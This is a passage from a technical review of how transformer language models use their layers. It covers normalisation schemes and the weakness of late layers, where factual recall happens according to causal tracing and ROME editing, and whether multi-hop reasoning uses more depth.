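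*Mix-LN* (Li, Yin and Liu, 2024) found this pattern in BERT-Large, an older post-norm model from Google. Removing an early layer harmed its question answering much less than removing a late one, and removing layer 2 or 3 even helped slightly. Llama 2 7B, a pre-norm model, showed the opposite pattern. These two models differ in many other ways, so Li and colleagues also trained two 130-million-parameter models with the same data and training objective, changing only where they normalise. In the post-norm model, removing any one early layer did little harm, but removing one of the last few did much more. In the pre-norm model, removing almost any layer after the first did little harm. At this size, therefore, the placement of Norm caused the difference.

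Post-norm is hard to train, which helps explain why most developers chose pre-norm. At 250 million parameters, the post-norm model's perplexity stayed above 1,400, while the pre-norm model reached 21.9. Li and colleagues' design, Mix-LN, uses post-norm in the first quarter of the layers and pre-norm in the rest. It lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 18.18 in a model with 1 billion parameters. But Mix-LN failed to converge when Sun, Song and colleagues (*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, 2025) trained a model of that size for twice as many steps.

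### The curse of depth

Sun and colleagues call the weakness of late layers in pre-norm models the "curse of depth". They removed single layers from Llama 2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models and found that most late layers had little effect on MMLU scores. They also showed that, under simplifying assumptions, the stream's variance (roughly, its squared length divided by its width) grows at least in proportion to the number of layers and at most exponentially. With exponential growth, deep layers pass on their input almost unchanged. The derivation does not show that the variance grows that fast in real models, and with slower growth, deep layers can change their input more.

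Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies layer n's normalised input by 1/√n, so the input is half its usual size at layer 4 and an eighth at layer 64. In a 130-million-parameter model, this kept the variance at the last layer to about 25, compared with 175 without scaling. Removing deep layers also did more damage than it did without scaling, which suggests that those layers had become more useful.

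The square-root argument implies that the scaling remedy should make late layers weaker. Without scaling, layer 64 adds a vector of length 1 to a stream of length about 8. With scaling, if a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, layer 64 adds a vector of length 1/8 to a stream of length about 2.2. Its relative contribution falls from about an eighth to about a seventeenth. Scaling can therefore strengthen late layers only through its effect on training, for example by preventing the stream from growing much faster.

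Srivastava and Kanan also tested LayerNorm Scaling, as did Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*. The table shows next-token loss in nats. The studies used different texts, so losses are comparable only within a row.

| Source | Model size | Training tokens per parameter | Pre-norm | With scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and Kanan | 6.7 billion | 2 | 2.55 | 2.46 |
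| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | 3 | 2.69 | 2.50 |
| Sun and colleagues | 1 billion | 9 | 2.83 | 2.75 |
| Kapl and colleagues | 1.7 billion | 235 | 1.96 | 1.97 |
| Kapl and colleagues | 360 million | 556 | 2.18 | 2.16 |

The gains from scaling are large in short training runs and almost disappear in long ones. Training length is probably not the only reason, because scaling still raised average benchmark accuracy from 48.0% to 50.9% in a 1.3-billion-parameter model that Srivastava and Kanan trained on 80 tokens per parameter. However, they trained without weight decay, which may have left the pre-norm model with more growth for scaling to correct. *IMU-1* (Grigorev, 2026) reports a small gain. Scaling alone lowered the training loss of an 8-layer test model by 0.36%, and the recipe for a 30-layer model included it.

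A lower loss does not prove that late layers do more. In the models that Kapl and colleagues trained, late layers did less with scaling: intermediate predictions resembled the final ones earlier, and accuracy peaked at an earlier layer. Srivastava and Kanan found that the learned gains largely undo the scaling. In the last layer of their 24-layer model, the formula gives a factor of about 0.2, but with the gains included, the factor for attention never fell below about 0.75 of its value in the first layer.

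### Letting the stream grow

Srivastava and Kanan's own method, LayerRoPE, makes the stream longer. For each place where attention or the MLP reads from the stream or writes to it, all layers share one gain vector, and the model adjusts that vector according to the layer number. For layer n, counting from 1, the size of the adjustment is

e^α · n^β

where α and β are learned numbers, separate for each place. The method also rotates pairs of entries in the gain vector by an angle that depends on the layer. Every β starts at −0.5, which for reading is the same rule as LayerNorm Scaling. During training, the β for writing became positive, so later layers read less but write more. In the 1.3-billion-parameter models, the factor for writing grew 6 to 25 times from the first layer to the last.

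LayerRoPE's stream ended up with 4 times the variance of an ordinary pre-norm model's and 14 times that of a model with LayerNorm Scaling. But LayerRoPE predicted text better than either, and reached the pre-norm model's loss with an estimated 3.4 times less computation. High variance in the stream is therefore not harmful in itself, as long as later layers can adjust what they read and write. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (Byun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) instead limits what each part reads so that the stream grows less, and also reports strong results in models of up to 3 billion parameters.

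Srivastava and Kanan trained models with 48 to 512 layers. At a single shared learning rate, pre-norm models stopped improving after 256 layers and were worse at 512. Models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while those with LayerRoPE improved almost steadily up to 512.

When Srivastava and Kanan tuned the learning rate for each method and depth, LayerRoPE still had the lowest loss at every depth. LayerNorm Scaling still broke down, but they do not list pre-norm among the methods that broke down, so pre-norm's earlier failure at 512 layers may have come partly from the shared learning rate. The models were also tiny. The deepest had 111 million parameters and four times as many layers as entries in its residual vector, far from the proportions Liu and Gore recommend. The depth tests compared only losses, so they do not show what the last few hundred layers were doing.

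### Counting the layers that matter

In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models of the same width with 12 to 32 layers and tuned the learning rate for each. They then replaced one layer at a time with the linear map that best reproduced its output, and counted the layer as effective if the replacement raised the loss by more than 10%.

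| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 900 million | 12 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 13.47 |

Adding 20 layers to the 12-layer model produced only 6 more effective layers. Elsewhere, Muhtar and colleagues give the 12-layer model an effective share of 0.75, which would be 9 layers rather than 12, but even with that figure the share falls with depth. The other layers may still do something the model needs, even if a linear map can replace them.

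Muhtar and colleagues then tested four common design choices that might raise the count: weight decay, longer training texts, attention heads that share keys and values, and mixture-of-experts layers. They group these as forms of sparsity because each reduces how many weights or connections play a significant part at once. All four reduced the variance of the stream. In models with 16 layers, moderate weight decay raised the effective share from 0.75 to 0.81, a gain of only one layer. Mixture-of-experts layers raised it from 0.81 to 0.94, a gain of two layers. This agrees with earlier signs that answers settle later in mixture-of-experts models.

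Low variance alone is not enough. Stronger weight decay reduced the variance further, but the effective share fell to 0.69 and perplexity rose. Very long training texts had a similar effect.

Combining the methods made a larger difference. When Muhtar and colleagues increased the number of layers from 16 to 32 but kept the total number of parameters the same, the effective share fell from 0.75 to 0.53 and average accuracy on two benchmarks fell by half a point. With longer texts, weight decay, shared keys and values, and experts, the 32-layer model returned to 0.75 and scored 44.1%, against 39.5% for the original 16-layer model. Some of that gain probably came from the experts themselves, which improved perplexity even without extra depth. Still, large open models that already use experts may waste fewer layers than a dense model of the same depth.

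### Growing a model and running it in a loop

Kapl and colleagues added layers during training while keeping the final architecture the same. They started with four layers. After each stage of training, they copied four layers from the middle of the stack, inserted the copies there and continued training. Their largest model ended with 24 layers and 1.7 billion parameters. This method is called MIDAS, and their own variant, LIDAS, centres the copied block more exactly. They compared both with ordinary training at full depth. Growing the model made training about 1.3 times as fast, because the early stages have fewer layers to run.

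| Training method | Next-token loss | Maths word problems | Same, after extra maths training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full depth from the start | 1.96 | 13.8% | 23.3% |
| MIDAS | 1.97 | 16.1% | 24.0% |
| LIDAS | 1.96 | 18.6% | 24.6% |

The grown models predicted ordinary text no better, but they solved more maths problems. Extra training on maths text narrowed this gap. The grown models also used their later layers more. On a task that required tracking the values of variables, the tuned lens showed that the ordinary model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also harmed the grown models more.

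Even so, different layers in the grown models may do similar work. The inserted layers start as copies, and the model seems to learn a block of four layers that it repeats with variations. Swapping two neighbouring blocks in the middle of the stack did fairly little harm, but reversing the order of four layers did much more, especially at the boundary between two blocks. Kapl and colleagues compare this to a looped model, which runs the same layers several times.

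Srivastava and Kanan trained a looped design called Parcae alongside ordinary models with the same number of parameters. At 770 million parameters, both store 18 layers, but Parcae runs the middle 6 eight times, for 60 layer steps per token. Parcae's perplexity was 18.66 against the ordinary model's 20.28 at 140 million parameters, and 12.49 against 12.80 at 770 million, so its advantage shrank from 8% to about 2% as the models grew. These results show that extra layer steps can help even when they add no new weights. They don't show that looping is a better use of computation, because the larger Parcae model does more than three times as many layer steps as the ordinary one.

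### Giving late layers fewer weights

Another response is to accept that late layers do less and make them smaller. In *Tapered Language Models*, Bayat, Behrouz and Courville (2026) moved MLP capacity between layers while keeping the total parameter count the same. In a 440-million-parameter model, widening the first third of the layers lowered perplexity from 16.28 to 15.96, while widening the last third raised it to 17.29. A smooth taper, from 1.5 times the normal MLP width in the first layer to half the normal width in the last, lowered perplexity to 14.44.

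That last result may overstate the benefit. A straight-line taper between the same two widths reached only 15.96, though the two tapers never differ by more than about a tenth of the normal width. This large a gap from so small a change suggests that chance or some detail of the training run played a part. Gains in larger models were also much smaller. Across the four architectures tested, average accuracy rose by about 0.55 percentage points at 760 million parameters and 0.27 at 1.3 billion, although Bayat and colleagues say that the benefit does not diminish with size.

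The proposed explanation for the benefit of tapering comes from measurements of GPT-2 models, in which MLP outputs align more closely with the existing residual stream in deeper layers. If late MLPs mostly strengthen features that are already there, they may need fewer weights. But tapering would also help if late layers could do more and training left that capacity unused, so its success does not show why late layers contribute less.

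### Architecture, objective or task?

The matched models from Li and colleagues are the best evidence that architecture matters, since changing only the normalisation moved the weak layers from one end of the stack to the other. But Kapl and colleagues got more use out of late layers by growing their models, without changing the final design, so pre-norm seems to make weak late layers likely but not inevitable.

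Some of the weakness would remain in any standard transformer. In an 80-layer model, the output of layer 80 for one token can affect later tokens only through the token the model chooses. The output of layer 79 can also affect them through attention in layer 80. The last few layers therefore have little to do except predict the next token. This cannot explain why the change in Llama 3.1 70B comes halfway through its 80 layers.

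The training objective and the training text probably explain part of the rest. The grown and ordinary models had almost the same loss but different maths scores, so minimising the average next-token loss barely favours the solution that uses more depth. If extra layers mainly help by averaging out errors, as Liu and colleagues suspect, no single late layer needs to be indispensable, whatever the normalisation. A better residual design might then lower the loss without producing longer chains of computation, and producing them would require training that rewards them. Liu and colleagues themselves suggest looking for architectures that encourage layers to build on each other.

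Some large open models already depart from the plain design. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), a large dense model, also normalises each part's output, with gains that start smaller in deeper models. DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Kimi K3 changed the residual connection itself. If plain addition is the main cause of weak late layers, the late layers in these three models should contribute more, and pruning them should do more damage than it did in Llama 2. If the objective or the text is the main cause, their late layers should be much like those of older models. Muhtar and colleagues and Csordás and colleagues studied models without these new connections, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

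## Where are facts recalled, and does the place move with size?

If late layers mostly refine a prediction, the facts behind it should enter the residual stream earlier. A model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" stores that connection in its weights, and some layer has to add it to the residual stream. Researchers have looked for that layer since 2022, mostly in models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. They agree on a rough region of the network but not on which part of the layer retrieves the fact, and there is little evidence on whether the region moves as models grow.

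### Tracing one fact through a model

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, so their findings are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use the method. It runs the same prompt three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researcher saves the vector for every token after every layer.
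2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell what the sentence is about, and the probability of "Seattle" collapses.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the researcher puts one saved clean vector back at one token and one layer. The remaining layers run as usual.

The effect of that vector is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, traced a similar prompt through GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. The probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.401, its effect would be 0.4. Repeating the restored run for every token and layer gives a map of how much each vector raises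 the probability of "Seattle".

Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 facts. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a vector helped in two places. One was the last token of the prompt in the late layers, as expected, since the model makes its prediction there. The other was the last token of the subject (the "le" of "Needle"), where restoring the vector at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at this token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6.

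They also restored early vectors while holding the MLPs at their corrupted outputs. The vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of it, so the MLPs in between must add something needed to produce the answer. Holding attention at its corrupted outputs produced no such change. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLPs recall facts about a subject at its last token, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

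"Middle" is a loose label here, because layer 15 of 48 is about a third of the way through the network, and later papers call much the same region "early".

### Three steps to an answer

A year later, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, described how the fact gets from the subject to the prediction. They used about 1,200 facts that GPT-2 XL knew and about as many that GPT-J knew. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", their account has three steps:

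1. Early MLPs enrich the vector at the last token of "Beats Music" with many facts about the company.
2. Attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention in the upper layers uses the relation to pick "Apple" out of the enriched vector.

The evidence for the first step comes from decoding the subject's vector with the logit lens. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". On average, nearly half of the top 50 tokens were related to the subject. That share fell by about 88% when Geva and colleagues set the early MLP outputs to zero, ten layers at a time, and by less than 30% when they did the same to attention.

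For the other two steps, they stopped the last token from attending to parts of the prompt. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. In GPT-2 XL, the attention output decoded to the final answer in at least one layer for 68% of the facts, compared with 31% for the MLP output. The answer ranked only about 1,000th in the subject's own vector, so attention was selecting it rather than just copying the top entry.

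Attention heads may also store some facts. In 30% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, the weights of a single head linked the subject to that answer. Most of these heads were in layers 24 to 45, in the upper half of the model.

A late MLP can also do part of the recall. Lv, Chen and Zhang (2024) studied prompts about the capitals of 15 countries in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*. In the 12-layer GPT-2 small, attention heads first carried "France" to the end of the prompt, and the MLP in the 11th layer then changed the prediction from "France" to "Paris". Neither word appeared in the logit lens reading of that MLP's output. But part of the output pointed almost exactly in the direction from "France" to "Paris", so adding the output to the residual stream moved "Paris" above "France" in the ranking.

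### Does the traced place predict where an edit works?

If a fact sits in a particular layer, changing that layer's weights should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with a method called ROME, which treats the second weight matrix of an MLP, W, as a lookup table. The matrix turns a key k, which stands for the subject, into a value that the MLP adds to the stream. To make the model answer "Paris" for the Space Needle, they first search for a value v\* that produces this answer, and then change the matrix to

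W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, with Λ = (v\* − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v\*. The change uses C, a record of which keys are common in ordinary text, to disturb those keys as little as possible. In a two-dimensional example where C is the identity matrix and k is (1, 0), only the first column of W changes, so a subject with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value.

In 7,500 test edits of GPT-2 XL, the new answer almost always became more likely than the old one, and it did so for 96% of rephrased prompts. The model's answers about related subjects mostly stayed the same. Edits at the 18th layer, close to the peak of the causal traces, carried over best to rephrased prompts. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the facts are stored.

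Hase and colleagues then compared traces and edits one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Many traces peaked in layers such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range of 4 to 9 that editing methods usually target, but editing still worked. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, edits were on average slightly less successful for facts with a stronger trace there (correlation −0.13), and in most other layers the two were almost unrelated. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the trace raised this only to 94.8%.

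Those percentages are less striking than they look, because ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for the traces to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and the objection still held. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and the traces never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

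Causal tracing still has some value despite this result, because it pointed to the right token and, on average, to a good range of layers. The two studies also measured different things, since Meng and colleagues compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues argue that tracing shows where information is carried, while editing shows where a change can override it. In a running sum, these can be different places. In the made-up model with four layers, subtracting 2 from the answer score at either layer 3 or layer 4 changes the answer to "Lyon", whichever layers supported "Paris". A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the edited layer held the fact.

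### Other model families

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are old and closely related designs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments on 17 models from the GPT, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, including Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1. Each test used 100 facts.

Causal tracing again pointed to the early layers at the subject's last token. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring the MLPs there had a larger effect than restoring attention. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, restoring early attention had the larger effect, concentrated in the fourth of 28 layers. The results for the other Qwen sizes were less one-sided, with both attention and the MLPs contributing.

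A second test gave a different result. Choe and colleagues restored a clean vector, then put back the corrupted output of either attention or the MLP in the layers where that component's effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored effect this removed.

| Model | Layers | Attention corrupted | MLP corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 11% | 89% |
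| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 8% | 84% |
| R1-trained Qwen 1.5B | 28 | 0% | 84% |

By this test, MLPs account for most of the factual recall in all four models. Choe and colleagues consider the test less reliable for attention, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer. In a third test, they therefore set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the subject's last token and counted how many of the resulting top tokens fitted the subject. Zeroing early attention substantially reduced this count in most Qwen models, and they conclude that these models store many facts in early attention.

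The three tests also fit a simpler explanation. Attention could combine the subject's tokens, so that "le" becomes part of "Space Needle", and the MLPs could then recall the facts. Restoring attention would help because later MLPs would receive a clean input, and zeroing it would hurt because their input would not identify the subject. However, Choe and colleagues found the same difference between families for single-token subjects, which leave nothing to combine. This counts against the explanation, at least in its simplest form.

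It is also unclear whether architecture causes the difference. None of MLP width, number of attention heads, attention type or vocabulary size separated the two groups. Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, for example, use the same type of attention. The models trained to imitate R1 mostly kept the pattern of the model they started from, so the cause may lie in the original training.

### Same questions, different layers

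The format of a test can change which layers seem to matter, even when the questions stay the same. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested the models on MMLU in three ways. Two of the tests compared the probabilities the models gave to supplied text, and only the first few layers mattered. In the third, the models had to write their answers, and removing middle or late layers also lowered scores substantially.

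How much each layer matters also depends on the task. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing an early layer lowered accuracy on HellaSwag by up to 30 percentage points, while removing a middle or late one made almost no difference. On MathQA, a multiple-choice maths test, the largest loss was only about 6 points, but removing middle layers also lowered accuracy. On GSM8K, where the model writes out a solution, removing a layer from Qwen3 8B lowered accuracy by more than 50 points in the worst cases, with sharp drops at layers 6, 23 and 35 (the last layer, counting from zero).

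Song and colleagues conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend mainly on shallow layers. But their clearest retrieval result comes from a task in which the model looks up the value paired with a given key, which tests reading the prompt, not recalling facts from training. Removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy on that task by up to 80 points, while removing any later layer had almost no effect. Removing some middle layers, particularly layers 8 and 10, also lowered accuracy in the older Llama 1 7B.

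Their science questions come closer to testing stored facts, because the model answered them with and without supporting text. Losing a layer hurt the model less when it had the text, and the difference was largest for the middle and late layers. This may be because those layers help recall facts that the text would otherwise supply, but the text could also have made the questions easier.

### Several sizes of one family

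There is little evidence on whether the place moves with size. The clearest figures come from Lv and colleagues, who recorded where three sizes of GPT-2 turned a country into its capital. The table counts layers from 1 and gives relative depth in brackets. The first measure is the layer where the capital overtakes the country in the logit lens. The second is the layer whose MLP Lv and colleagues identify as making the change.

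| Model | Layers | Capital overtakes country | MLP makes the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 11 (0.92) | 11 (0.92) |
| GPT-2 medium | 24 | 16 (0.67) | 16 (0.67) |
| GPT-2 large | 36 | 23 (0.64) | 28 (0.78) |

The relative depth of the change falls as model size increases on the first measure, but falls and then rises again on the second. Three small models and one kind of fact are too few to establish a trend. The depth also depends on the task. For the question of which company developed a product, the corresponding change in GPT-2 small came at layer 9 (0.75). In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the country-to-capital change came in two steps, at layers 20 and 23 (0.63 and 0.72), which are relative depths close to those in the two larger GPT-2 models.

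These figures describe the last step of recall, at the end of the prompt. For the earlier step, at the subject's last token, Choe and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with 24 to 48 layers, and found the main effects in the early layers at every size. But "early" is too broad to show whether this step stays at the same layer number or the same relative depth. Wolfram and Schein found that the first layers of a deep and a shallow model matched almost one to one in one pair. If this holds more generally, the earlier step should stay near the same layer number and take up a smaller share of the layers as models get deeper.

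The part of the layer that matters most, attention or the MLP, does not change steadily with size either. In the zeroing test, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B depended mainly on early MLPs, but Llama 3.2 3B, between them in size, depended mainly on early attention. GPT-2 large relied on early attention more than the smaller GPT-2 models did. The method may explain some of this variation. Zeroing five consecutive layers removes 42% of the stack in GPT-2 small but only 10% in GPT-2 XL, so the same test is much harsher on a shallow model.

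*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) compares ROME edits layer by layer in a transformer and a state space model, but both have 2.8 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't show whether the place where facts are recalled moves with size.

### Larger models recall more facts

There is much better evidence on how much models recall. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checked whether the references were real, accurate and relevant. They scored the results from 0 to 1. For 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they fitted

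quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Size alone explained 42% of the variation, and the topic another 18%.

For a topic with 1.2 million works, such as climate change, the formula gives 0.26 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.81 for one with 405 billion. For a topic with 32 works, it gives 0.04 for the smaller model and 0.35 for the larger one. Larger models also recalled less famous papers. The references that Llama 3.1 8B got right had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B model.

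These results don't show where recall happens, because Smith and colleagues did not look inside the models and their formula includes the number of parameters but not the number of layers. They suggest that a small model has to store many facts in overlapping directions, and that the rare ones are lost to interference. This could happen at any depth. Models can also recall more without adding layers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest score, 0.847, with the same 61 layers as the much smaller V3.

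The number of facts a model recalls can still distort comparisons of where it recalls them. Geva and colleagues tested each model only on facts that it got right, so in a comparison across sizes, the larger model's sample would tend to contain rarer facts. In Pythia, rare tokens settled in later layers than common ones, so recall could seem to move to later layers with size only because the facts had changed. A fair comparison would test every size on the same facts.

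### Does pruning show that facts are stored early?

Llama 2 models kept their scores on MMLU, which tests a lot of factual knowledge, after losing nearly half of their layers, mostly late ones. Even so, the evidence on recall gives several reasons to doubt that the facts are in the early layers.

Choosing an answer is easier than producing it, since a model that can no longer retrieve "Canberra" may still rank it above three worse options. Song and colleagues' results suggest that this difference matters, because middle and late layers became important on the same MMLU questions once the model had to write its answer. Gupta and colleagues' finding that the first token of a multi-token fact needs the most depth is consistent with this.

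Pruning also removed layers that seem to take part in recall. When Gromov and colleagues' simple method deletes 14 of the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B, it removes layers 18 to 31, including layers 20 and 23, where Lv and colleagues saw the model convert a country into its capital. If the model still answers exam questions after healing, either it does not need this step to choose between given options, or other layers can take over the step. Some attention heads in GPT-2 small can convert countries into capitals by themselves, so a model may be able to recall the same fact in more than one way.

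Damage from removing early layers is also weak evidence that they store facts. Those layers combine word pieces and gather context, and without them a model may not be able to process the question. In the lookup task, for example, early layers were critical even though the answer was in the prompt.

The evidence better supports a narrower version of the claim. Most of the enrichment at the subject's last token happens in the early and middle layers, and later MLPs add little there that the answer needs. Later layers are still needed at the last token of the prompt, where they select the right fact and turn it into a word. Pruning deletes a layer at both tokens, so it cannot separate the layer's effect at one from its effect at the other.

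## Where does multi-step reasoning happen, and do harder problems use more layers?

Some questions need two facts, and the model cannot look up the second until it has the first. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it has to identify the performer as John Lennon before it can recall Yoko Ono. Researchers call each lookup a hop. They call Lennon the bridge entity, because he links the two hops but the prompt never names him. Models often do the first hop in lower layers than the second. But tests on pretrained models have not found that harder problems use more layers.

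### Why depth limits the number of steps

A layer can use only what lower layers have written. If layer 10 writes "John Lennon" into the residual stream, the lookup of his wife has to happen in layer 11 or above. A longer prompt does not remove this limit, because attention in layer 11 reads vectors that layers 1 to 10 produced, whichever token they belong to. A 32-layer model therefore has to fit any chain of dependent steps into 32 layers before it predicts the next token. If each step took four layers, the chain could have at most eight steps. Wider layers would not raise that maximum, because the extra lookups they allow run in parallel.

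The facts also have to be stored in the right layers. Each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so if the bridge entity first appears at layer 9, the model can't retrieve a fact that only layer 6 can supply. It might then recall separately who performed "Imagine" and whom John Lennon married, but fail to combine the two. A looped model could still retrieve the second fact on a later pass, because it runs the same weights again.

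### A second fact that comes too late

In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues looked for this problem in six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Pythia families. They built 82,020 two-hop questions and dropped those that a model could still answer with part of the question missing, such as "The spouse of Imagine is". To see which entity a vector stood for, they used Patchscopes, which inserts the vector into a second prompt that leads the model to describe an entity. Patchscopes can detect entities in early layers that the logit lens misses.

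The table shows the average layer at which each entity first became readable in correctly answered questions, with relative depth in brackets.

| Model | Layers | Bridge entity, at the end of "Imagine" | Answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 (0.28) | 16.2 (0.51) |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 (0.19) | 16.9 (0.42) |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 (0.28) | 13.5 (0.42) |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 (0.34) | 30.7 (0.38) |

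On average, the bridge entity appeared before the answer in all six models. Llama 3 70B has two and a half times as many layers as the 8B model, but the gap between the bridge entity and the answer is about four layers in the 70B model and five in the 8B model. Most of the 70B model's additional layers before the answer come before the bridge entity. These gaps are rough because Patchscopes found the bridge entity in only 46 to 75% of these questions, and the averages for the bridge entity and the answer cover different sets of questions.

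Biran and colleagues then studied questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts separately. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later in these failures than in the successes. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier. The researchers suspected that the second hop often started too late, in layers that no longer held the fact it needed.

They tested this by giving the model a second pass through some of its layers. For example, they might save the vector after layer 15, run the prompt again and insert the saved vector after layer 5, so that layers 6 to 15 would process it twice. This "back-patching" corrected 32 to 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the token.

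These figures assume the best choice of layers. Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and an 80-layer model has 3,160 pairs. Some corrections may be luck, and nobody knows in advance which pair to use. The result shows that a second pass could often correct the answer, but it does not prove that the model failed because its later layers lacked a needed fact.

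### Larger models find the bridge more often

If depth were the main obstacle, larger models should be better at both hops. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) tested three sizes of Llama 2 on 45,595 prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder.

For the first hop, they used the logit lens at the end of the song title to read the probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder", then compared it with the same token's probability in an altered prompt. The entity test changes the song, for example to "Thriller", and the relation test changes "the singer" to something like "a plagiarist". The hop counts as successful if the probability is higher in the original prompt.

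For the second hop, they moved the residual vector slightly in the direction that makes "Stevie Wonder" more likely. The hop counts as successful if this brings the model's prediction closer to the one it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Chance is 0.5 for each hop. The table shows the success rate at the best layer.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, entity test | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
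| First hop, relation test | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Second hop | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 |

The larger models identified the bridge entity more often but were no better at using it. By the relation test, where chance is 25%, both hops succeeded on 38% of prompts in the 7B model and 43% in the 70B model. By the entity test, the success rate showed no upward trend with model size.

These averages combine kinds of question with very different results. For prompts about the president of a country identified by its anthem, the second hop succeeded more than 80% of the time at every model size. Yang and colleagues also changed only one layer at a time and tracked only the first token of a name, so their test could miss reasoning spread over several layers or tokens.

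### How many hops newer models manage

Models released after Llama 2 (2023) do much better. But a right answer does not prove that a model took both hops. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" because it has seen her name and the country in the same texts, or because it guessed a common answer. They therefore exclude questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

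In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) built questions from facts that rarely belong together, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to recall 86 and then name radon, without writing anything first. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
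| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance with four hops. The Gemini figures are less certain because users cannot switch off that model's written reasoning. Greenblatt wrote the start of the model's reply and marked any response that included reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

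More layers may not explain the improvement. None of the three developers has published a layer count, and Greenblatt's other tests suggest that depth is only part of what limits the models. Appending the numbers from 1 to 300 to the question raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop questions. These extra tokens are the same for every question, and each passes through the same layers, so they give the model more room to compute in parallel but cannot lengthen the longest chain of steps.

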